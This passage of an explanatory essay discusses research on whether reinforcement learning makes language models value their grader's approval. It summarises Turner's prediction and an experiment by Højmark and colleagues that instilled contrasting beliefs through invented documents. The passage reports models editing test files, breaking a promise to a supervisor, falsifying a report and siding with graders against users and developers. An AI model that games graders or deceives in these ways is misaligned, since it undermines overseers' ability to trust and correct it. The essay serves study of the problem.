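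He also published a prediction that evidence could refute, with these conditions for being wrong:

- A trained system faces a clear choice between more reward with the task undone and the task done with no more reward, and it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks.
- This results from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
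- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

He expects that nobody will publish such a result. He also makes a prediction about imitation, which would be wrong only if someone also repeated the result with a model trained on no text about AI, or showed convincingly in some other way that the cause was reinforcement learning rather than stories about misbehaving machines.

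Turner's prediction is hard to refute. Wu and Tang's models tampered with their tests without being told to, but only on programming problems that they mostly couldn't solve, so they never had a clear choice between reward and the task. A model that always did what its grader rated highly, but never interfered with the grader, wouldn't refute the prediction either.

### What a model means by "reward"

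What a model writes while it works on a problem can be hard to interpret. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing, "To get higher reward, I should do X." The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way AIs talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself. Of these, only the last is what he had argued against in 2022.

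A model's written reasoning can also omit a motive that affects its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation influenced behaviour, but a model can use information about its grader without valuing the grader's approval.

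Asking a model to choose between its grader and its user is also not a conclusive test of whether it seeks reward. One model in the same work reasoned that it should side with the users, as a loyal assistant would, because graders would reward that.

### Why outcome training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They call it "a natural attractor" for such training because working out what the grader scores highly earns a high reward under almost any reward function, whereas a trick for one kind of test helps only with that test. Christiano and Cotra had made similar arguments in 2022, but outcome training now takes place in programming environments that often contain visible clues about the grader, such as test files.

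They also argue that this motive would be hard to remove. Developers can usually correct a wrong aim by adding training cases where it earns low reward, as scattering the coin did in CoinRun. But a model that correctly predicts its grader will earn high reward in those cases too, so the updates won't correct its motive. If developers penalize it for lying, it may learn only that this grader penalizes lies.

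*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also reports various signs of such motives in existing models. It proposes that developers simply give high scores to a model that wants them, because they would lose little by doing so.

The argument gives a good reason to expect training to favour attention to the grader. It doesn't show that a model must value the grader's approval, since knowing how people will check the work also helps a model that is trying to do its task. Cheating isn't conclusive evidence that a model values approval either, because a model can cheat out of habit. Højmark and colleagues also make this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work.

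### The grader against the developer

To separate the motives, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the belief as fact. They did not state the belief in a prompt because the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

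In early trials, a model that learned one party's preference sometimes attributed it to other parties too. The final design therefore gave two parties opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies followed the grader, an attempt to please the leadership could not explain their behavior.

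Researchers tested four snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training on 14 programming evaluations. The later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. This increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Preferences among users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

Another experiment used a choice with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The invented documents said either that the grader wanted the task done and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. Here is what different motives would predict, followed by how often two of the snapshots broke their promise:

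| | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of finishing tasks | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| A commitment to honesty | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Loyalty to the developer | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| A wish for the grader's approval | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

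The late snapshot's behaviour fits a desire for the grader's approval much better than it fits the other motives. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Both snapshots had the same pretraining, so imitation alone cannot explain the growth. However, reinforcement learning may have brought out a role the model first learned from stories.

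The same method also produced evidence that cheating is more than a narrow habit. An outside group had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. When choosing between two ways of writing a loop, one model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the version without this training. The other model shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so training that rewarded one kind of cheating had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

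This is the strongest evidence so far that outcome training can produce something like a reward motive, but it comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also gave a wrong result for a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users. On three of four evaluations, that model appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to the model being hard to train, as it had started out leaning towards the grader.

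The late snapshot also comes close to the choice in Turner's definition. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it usually left the task undone, even though it also believed the leadership wanted it finished. But the result doesn't meet his conditions, because a promise is itself a reason not to use the tool, and the snapshot did not try to change how the grader worked.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it wants the grader's approval, either for its own sake or to protect some other goal from retraining. These two motives should lead to different behavior if the model believes that a grader will score its work but that nobody will ever use the score. A model that values approval for its own sake would still try to please that grader, while one that only wants to avoid retraining would have no reason to.
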